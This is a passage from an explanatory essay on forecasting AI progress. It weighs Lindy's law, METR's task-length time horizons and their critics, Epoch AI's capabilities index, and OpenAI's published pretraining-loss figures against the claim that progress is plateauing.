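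The rule follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. Let a be the trend's age and T its total length. The fraction of its life that has already passed, a/T, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last more than r further years if T is greater than a + r, which means that the fraction must be less than a/(a + r). So, for someone with no prior idea of how long such trends last:

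chance of lasting more than r further years = a/(a + r)

chance of ending within r years = r/(a + r)

Under this rule, a trend that has lasted a years has an r/(a + r) chance of ending within the next r years. That chance is 50 percent when r equals a, so the median remaining life equals the age. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is therefore 2/(7 + 2), or 22 percent. Within five years, roughly by the end of 2031, the chance is 5/12, or 42 percent.

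These numbers depend heavily on the starting date. The count could also start with the first reasoning models in late 2024, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew researchers to deep learning, or the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI its name.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 71% |
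| Alexander's starting date, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| Deep learning, 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 26% |
| AI as a field, 1956 | 70 years | 3% | 7% |

Calling the last row a single trend is a stretch, since the field went through long periods of slow progress. But the other rows are all defensible, and their estimates of the chance that the trend ends within five years range from about a quarter to almost three quarters. Choosing among them requires deciding whether reasoning models began a new trend or continued an old one, which Lindy's law can't determine.

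The law has a mixed record on the earlier cases. When the airspeed record stopped rising in 1976, powered flight was 73 years old, and the formula would have given less than a 3 percent chance that progress would end within two years. In 1975, when Moore's law was ten years old, the formula would have given it only an 18 percent chance of lasting another 45 years, but the transistor count was still growing in 2020. Two cases can't refute a rule about probabilities, especially when one of the dates is the moment a trend ended, but they illustrate a weakness in this rule, which gives a trend its best odds of lasting just before it stops.

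Alexander is also estimating when the trend will change shape, which could mean speeding up, so the 22 percent is not the chance of a plateau. If AI systems began to improve their successors much faster than people could, the old trend would end, but that would not support the mirror argument.

A trend can also last for years without reaching human level. Suppose AI performance on some measure doubles every year. If people are eight times better than AI on that measure, the trend has to last three more years for AI to match them. The chance of that under Lindy's law is 70 percent, counting the trend's age from Alexander's starting date. If people are a thousand times better, the trend has to last ten more years, and the chance falls to 41 percent.

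## Curves fitted to the length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed the most popular measure for extending the trend in AI progress, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

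### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from tasks that take a person less than a minute to ones that take more than a working day. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives a single slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. If one programmer takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no reliable timings for a task, it usually uses an expert's estimate.

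Next, METR runs an AI system six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits this formula to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here p is the system's chance of success and t is the task's length for people. A more capable system has a higher a, while b determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The chance of success is 50 percent when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50 percent time horizon is 2^(a/b). For example, if a = 3.5, b = 0.5 and t is in minutes, the 50 percent time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same system has an 80 percent time horizon of 19 minutes and a 99 percent time horizon of 13 seconds.

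This formula is also a logistic curve, but it describes how success falls as tasks get longer. Using it requires no assumption about how AI progresses over the years.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's time horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that METR calculates the time horizons without using release dates. The exponential growth is therefore an empirical finding rather than a result of how the time horizons are calculated.

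METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a time horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

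### The revision of January 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

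These figures show no sign of the slowdown that the mirror argument depends on. The doubling time is shorter for later starting dates, which suggests that growth has sped up.

But part of the change came from the tasks. With the new set, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for recent ones makes the trend steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

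The lengths of the longest tasks are the least well measured. METR had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and the time horizons of the newest models depend on these estimates more than those of older models do.

### The Wharton School's S-curve

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data could support a plateau just as well. METR had considered a logistic curve in its original paper and found that the inflection point would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted one to newer data, covering the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper.

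That date implies a ceiling, because a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's old tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. Half the ceiling is therefore about 100 minutes. If the fit were right, no AI system would ever have a time horizon much longer than 200 minutes.

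Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which separates the base abilities of language models from the abilities they gain when companies train them to reason:

time horizon = c · B · (1 + g · R)

B is base ability and R is reasoning ability, and each follows its own logistic curve over time. The constants c and g set how much they contribute, and R is zero for models without reasoning. In this fit, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning ability was projected to reach its inflection point on 6 June 2026.

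Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between each curve and METR's time horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential curve | 340 | 18 minutes |
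| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The comparison that the single logistic curve seems to win easily isn't fair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted that curve by minimizing the same error that the table reports. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. The table measures error in minutes, so an error of 20 percent is 12 seconds for a model with a time horizon of one minute and more than half an hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose time horizon was 173 minutes. Squaring the errors widens the gap further, so the score depends almost entirely on a few models from 2025. Missing one model's time horizon by 71 minutes would account for all of METR's error.

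The last row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. The model with two exponential parts can reproduce METR's curve exactly when the contribution of reasoning is set to zero, so it would fit at least as well as METR's curve if both were fitted in the same way. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to each AI model's success or failure on each task rather than to the time horizons in the table.

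Two more problems limit what we can conclude from the errors. Ge and colleagues tested every curve on the data they had used to fit it, and the logistic models have more adjustable numbers than METR's. A curve with more adjustable numbers can follow past data more closely without predicting better. They acknowledge both problems and say that continued exponential growth is plausible. They present their curves as a rival hypothesis to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are.

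They later turned the work into a position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They changed the title from a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially to a statement, beginning with *Position*, that they are not. In the abstract, they still say they are not making a rigorous forecast.

### What later models did

The estimated time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the implied ceiling of 200 minutes when Ge and colleagues wrote their paper. In December 2025 METR estimated it at 289 minutes on the old tasks, but the margin of error ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the true figure could have been below the ceiling.

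Its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, came out in February 2026. METR first estimated its time horizon at 14.5 hours, then at about 12 hours after correcting a statistical mistake in March. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives the margin of error as 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, which is 16 months of progress at the rate METR measured since 2023. METR's tasks could hardly set an upper limit on the time horizon, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones.

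These later figures come from the new tasks, which give recent models longer time horizons, so a fair test has to raise the ceiling too. Raising it by 55 percent, as much as GPT-5's time horizon rose, puts it at a little over five hours. The lowest plausible value for Opus 4.6 is barely compatible with that ceiling, and the best estimate is more than twice as high.

In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, or three times the adjusted ceiling. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks, but the single logistic curve had clearly failed within about three months of the paper.

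The model with separate curves for base ability and reasoning did better, but it also forecast too little progress. Its projections stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until early July 2026. Extending that trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of a little over six hours by early July, but Mythos already had one of at least 16 hours in May. The model's longer-term forecast of a plateau can only be tested with data from after July.

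Researchers at METR were surprised too. Early in 2026, when Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of roughly five hours, one of them predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The median forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than about 15. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and in May Mythos passed the low forecast of about 15 hours.

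The later models' results refute the claim that the ceiling is about three hours, but progress could still follow an S-curve with a much higher ceiling.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested the shape of the trend more fairly, by fitting four curves with the same statistical method. The method is a version of item response theory that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The ability of AI systems then follows one of four paths over time:

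- a straight line, which means exponential growth in the time horizon;
- a quadratic curve, which means superexponential growth;
- a power law, which can grow faster or slower than an exponential;
- a saturating curve, which is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

All four curves fit METR's data about equally well, including on a measure that estimates how well each would predict results left out of the fit. They give different dates for when AI will reach a 50 percent time horizon of one month or of 125 years. Moss takes the 125-year figure, a threshold for automating coding, from forecasters at the AI Futures Project. The ranges in brackets have a 95 percent chance of containing the date if the curve is right.

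| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The choice of curve matters more than the uncertainty within each one. Moss also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. The estimate of that date hardly changed from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

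Supporters of the mirror argument can fairly say that an S-curve fits METR's record as well as an exponential does. But it fits no better than the other curves, so the record is no reason to prefer it. METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its data, because it sees no slowdown and because early data hardly constrain the curve's ceiling.

Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the analysis left out the oldest models, going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full record best. Moss then added those models, but the four curves still fitted about equally well. The longer record has a visible bend that none of the smooth curves matches.

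The two also disagreed about the 80 percent time horizon. Suppose a system succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks of average difficulty. Its success rate on random one-hour tasks will be lower, because the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss put the 80 percent time horizon at about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for random ones. METR's figure was 42 minutes.

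Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that random tasks are the right standard but got 80 percent time horizons twice as long as METR's. Barry thinks Moss's horizons are too short because Moss treats rough estimates of task length as real timings. The dispute affects estimates of AI's current abilities more than forecasts, since Moss finds that switching to random tasks delays the 125-year date by 10 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

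### Whether every doubling is an equal step

An exponential trend in task length would be easier to interpret if each doubling required a similar improvement in AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether it does, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated how difficult each task was for AI based on which systems solved it, and compared that with the time people needed.

Difficulty rose steadily with task length for most tasks, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose time horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

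GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and Lee gives 40 minutes for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from December 2024. Most of the growth between them was therefore in the range where longer tasks were barely harder, which makes the fast trend since 2023 less impressive than it looks.

The later growth can't be explained in the same way, because all of it was above the flat range. Between o1 and Mythos, the time horizon grew at least 24-fold in about a year and a half, doubling roughly every four months. Nguyen and Fithian's correction applies to how much ability the growth in time horizons represents, and they don't dispute that this growth has been exponential.

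### Software, and half the time

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to the excitement over Mythos. He objects that the chart covers only software tasks, so it doesn't show that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. One of his examples is watching a new two-hour film and discussing the plot sensibly.

METR agrees. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A field whose time horizon is a hundredth of the one for software is 6.6 doublings behind, which is 2.4 years at the rate METR has measured since 2023, or 3.6 years at the rate since 2019. Either delay would fit within the five years that "soon" allows, but only if progress in that field is as fast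 as in software. These measurements do not cover physical work.

Marcus's other main objection is that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, since unreliability is the central problem with current AI. He also denies that Mythos "broke" the chart, as some commentators feared, because METR's tasks are still hard enough to test whether a system succeeds 80 or 95 percent of the time.

METR replies that the 80 percent time horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50 percent one, and it expects the same at higher success rates. Measuring a 99 percent time horizon would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. This reply addresses the objection to the trend, but the 80 percent time horizon is still much shorter. Naam puts it at 4 hours for Mythos, a quarter of the model's 50 percent time horizon. Nobody has measured how far behind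 AI is on jobs where one failure in five is too many.

### Tidy tasks and a few timed programmers

Nathan Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. He cites METR's original paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from real ones. A program has to be able to score the results, which excludes most questions of judgement. The tasks involve no other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely do lasting damage.

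METR accepts this and has published evidence for it. AI systems did worse on its messier tasks, and worse still when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. In one of its *Notes*, from March 2026, METR reports on code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real software projects. The projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed the tests.

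This objection is stronger than the ones about software and success rates, because it applies even to the work that METR measures. In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents inside OpenAI completed only 46 percent of research tasks estimated to take two to four hours, although Mythos had reached a time horizon of 16 hours on METR's tasks months earlier.

Witkin also criticizes METR's choice of people to compare with AI, calling them a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR answers that they are skilled professionals, but agrees that they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project. It recommends reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or an outside contractor two hours. Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times faster.

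Errors in estimating how long tasks take people affect the time horizon much more than the doubling time. If every task really took people half as long as METR estimates, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same because the ratio between any two models' horizons would not change. The doubling time changes only if the percentage error differs between short and long tasks.

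*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) confirmed this with METR's data in November. Every variation of the analysis moved the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would make all time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so ignoring them makes the horizons shorter, not longer as Witkin has in mind.

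The trend could still be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers. The long tasks would then look too short relative to the easy ones, and METR would have underestimated how fast time horizons are growing. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

The small number of timed tasks is more worrying for the newest models. METR has no timed attempts at 26 long tasks, so it can't correct its estimates of their length by averaging. Barry recalls hearing that when METR had both an estimate and a real timing for a task, only about 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three. If estimates get worse as tasks get longer, both the time horizon and the growth rate could be wrong, and METR couldn't tell from the data in which direction.

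### Longer tasks and open-ended ones

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

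This counts against the forecast by Ge and colleagues that progress would begin to flatten after July 2026, but it isn't conclusive, because METR changed the tasks again and only some of the capabilities followed the trend. As tasks get longer, METR also has to rely more on estimates of how long people would take, since few people can spend weeks on a test.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgement, and AI did much worse on those. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America gives a likely reason for the gap. Companies have improved their models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. That is much harder when it may take months to find out whether an answer was good, as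 with choosing a new research direction.

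## Composite scores and training loss

METR's time horizon depends on one organization's tasks, most of them in software. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead combines the results of dozens of benchmarks from different sources into one score for each model.

AI systems quickly approach the highest achievable score on a single benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Two years later, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent, with little room to score higher because about 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, so MMLU scores alone would wrongly suggest that progress almost stopped after GPT-4.

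### One scale for many tests

Ho and colleagues use a formula that predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. With this formula, they can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests.

Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88 percent on it, which puts B 20 points above A. On the hard benchmark, B scores 27 percent, so that benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above B's capability. Model C scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, so C is 10 points above B and 30 above A.

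Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since such models do little to link the benchmarks together. A program then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. The program did not use release dates, so it found the steady rise in capability over time without assuming it.

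The units are arbitrary, since adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scale has no maximum. When the index was new, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

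Benchmarks differ in how long they remain useful. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but a model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its score from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, and only 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 14 points a year, that takes them about two and a half years on WeirdML and less than one year on ARC-AGI.

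The index avoids saturation because harder benchmarks can still distinguish between models after scores on the easier ones approach 100 percent. This works only while people keep making harder tests. Epoch AI now requires each model to have at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, so a model that did nearly perfectly on everything would not qualify. The difficulty of new tests is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated it, because hardly any model has done well on those tests yet.

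A single number also hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are far from covering all economically useful tasks. A rise in the index is therefore better evidence about AI's ability to do computer work than about its ability to do most paid work.

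### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

The study fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend once, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five could only accelerate or, in some cases, stay straight. The most extreme reaches infinity on a particular date.

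To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted them to the early data and checked their forecasts of later models. It then added one more data point and repeated the process. Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. Unlike the comparison by Ge and colleagues, this method tests a curve only on data that weren't used to fit it.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts overall on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the results don't establish a precise growth rate.

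WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies have not trained them for such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about one year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to detect a change.

The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than it looks because all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that AI progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

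It is also unclear whether reasoning models caused the whole change. Ho and colleagues found a break in their capability scores in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI gives the same month. But when Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

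None of the eight curves in the April study levels off. The study could have detected a slowdown, since the bent line and the pair of lines can both become less steep, but it could not have detected a ceiling. This result counts against the claim that AI had already passed its inflection point by early 2026, but an S-curve that flattens in 2029 could look the same so far.

### A straight line and a record score

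Epoch AI updated the ECI trend in September 2026. The best score had risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among other models. If 5 points still corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, the time horizon would have doubled about every four months for reasoning models and every ten months for the others.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June, and no model in the data for that update had beaten it by the end of August. By then, the trend line had risen to about 165.

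The lull ended when GPT-6 Astra reached 169 and Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. From its line, Epoch AI had predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90 percent chance that the next record would be between 164 and 174, so Fable 5.2 was at the top of the range. Bogaart and colleagues call its score just one data point. Epoch AI had also just changed its statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average.

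There is other evidence of a recent acceleration. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025, as the blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Supporters of the mirror argument could reply that the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line. Suppose the trend for reasoning models, which went from about 137 in September 2024 to 162 in June 2026, was the middle half of a logistic curve. That curve would have stayed within half a point of a straight line, a difference too small to notice when individual models are often a point or more off the trend.

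This curve would have a ceiling of about 174.5, and the best models would have needed almost three more years to reach 174. Fable 5.2 reached 174 in five months, which is strong evidence against this particular curve but not against one with a much higher ceiling. For example, a logistic curve that runs from 50 to 250 would have been even straighter over the same period.

### OpenAI's record of training loss

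The ECI measures finished models. Pretraining loss measures an earlier stage, in which a company trains a base model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. The usual formula is

loss = average of −ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100 percent would have a loss of zero.

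AI companies usually keep these figures secret, but in November 2026 OpenAI published its own, going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity and measures it on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
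|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open mathematical problems |

The probabilities are geometric averages, calculated from the loss on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms. They rose by only ten percentage points while the models went from holding a conversation to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve.

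Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote the post, says it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels of loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. So even a perfect forecast of the loss would not show which jobs AI can do.

The loss fell unevenly. thezvi points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025). The loss then dropped steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes the drop mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

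The flat stretch was a lull, as in Toronto's SARS outbreak, though a forecaster who saw this record in late 2025 could easily have concluded that pretraining was near its ceiling. AI kept improving during the lull, and the ECI score of OpenAI's best model rose from 126 with GPT-4 to 155 in December 2025.

### Whether the drop is real

Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi, who reports Ord's concern, doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text.

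Changes in how models divide text into tokens may distort comparisons of loss. OpenAI introduced a new method with GPT-4o in 2024, and its published figures may not correct for the change. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model is just as good. This could have hidden some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it would not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

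Using code as the test text could matter more. Pachocki acknowledges that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what OpenAI trained them on. Similarly, a newer model could do better on this test because its training data contained more code, without improving as much at predicting other text.

Microsoft tested its own base model, MAI-2, on the same code with the same tokens. The loss was 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and far below GPT-4's, so at least part of the improvement since GPT-4 is not unique to OpenAI's models. But this single result doesn't show how fast the improvement happened, and it has the same weakness of using only code.

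The ECI shows no comparably sharp change. OpenAI's best score rose 14 points in less than a year, from 155 in December 2025 to 169 with GPT-6 Astra. That is at least as fast as the trend since late 2024, but the score was already rising steadily before 2026, while the loss went from almost flat to a steep drop. The drop in loss may exaggerate the improvement in the base models, or much of that improvement may not have shown up in benchmark scores yet. Improvements in loss may also raise the ECI less than improvements in reasoning do.

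### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pachocki published the figures to propose that AI companies use loss to set common limits on how far they develop their models. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss alone is a poor measure for this purpose. A company can use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing the model's pretraining loss.

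The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) gives Kaplan's figures, which include scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The table compares these scores with Epoch AI's public ones.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

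GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores about 20 points higher, as large a gap as that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A limit based on loss would have applied to GPT-4.5 before it applied to o3, although o3 is the stronger model. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have practically the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index relies mostly on the company's private benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. But both indexes rank OpenAI's four models in the same order, with similar gaps between them. Kaplan's point therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

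Lower loss still seems to go with greater ability among models that companies train in similar ways after pretraining. For example, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are both models without reasoning, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores about 10 points higher. Pachocki also concedes Kaplan's main point. He says one weakness of the measure is that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its loss.

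Loss and reasoning are therefore better seen as two sources of progress, each of which can stall while the other continues. According to thezvi, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025 came from reasoning and other training done after the base model. In 2026 the base models began improving quickly again. A plateau in either source would not show that AI as a whole was levelling off.

### How much further loss can fall

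No model can reach a loss of zero, because programmers can write the same program in different ways and nobody can predict every choice. The lowest possible loss, or floor, depends on how much of the text is truly unpredictable. Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know where this floor is.

Without knowing the floor, we can't tell from the loss record how far along the curve AI is. The loss fell by 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the model that began solving open mathematical problems. By then, OpenAI had achieved 68 percent of the improvement possible after GPT-3.5 if the floor is 0.65, but only 29 percent if it is 0.2.

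Even if researchers found the floor, it would limit prediction, not ability. Pachocki expects the loss to fall more slowly as models approach it, while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. This is plausible because most tokens in a program, such as closing brackets, are easy to guess, while a few depend on working out what the program is supposed to do. A model that learns to predict those few becomes much more useful, but its average loss hardly changes. On this view, a flattening loss curve could accompany the fastest progress yet. Pachocki's figures don't test this prediction, because they include no independent measure of the size of each leap in ability.

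The ECI would give a clearer warning of a plateau than training loss, since it has no built-in maximum and includes the effects of reasoning. But neither measure includes a human baseline. Fable 5.2's score of 174 shows how far it is ahead of GPT-5, but not whether it is better than an accountant at accounting. Loss is even harder to compare with human performance, because a programmer can write excellent code and still be bad at predicting the next token in someone else's.

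## What drives progress and what could end it

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* concluded that growth in the size of OpenAI's training runs had only paused. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much computing as the one before, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which many people had found disappointing. Someone who fitted a curve to these runs in the autumn of 2025 could easily have concluded that growth was over. The article looked at the causes instead. OpenAI had too few chips for a much larger run, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computing into better performance. New data centres would end the shortage. The next year, OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply.

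Early data from an S-curve contain almost no information about where it will level off. But analysts can count chips, power stations and words of text, estimate when each would run short, and work out whether a shortage would stop progress or only delay it.

### Chips and electricity

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated for the publication Transformer what a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's would have required in 2025. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. The chips in common use in 2025 were about three times as good, so the larger run would have needed some 800,000 of them for months. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of that year, and it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Making training runs a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic.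 Doing so every three years would require about fivefold growth each year, which might be feasible.

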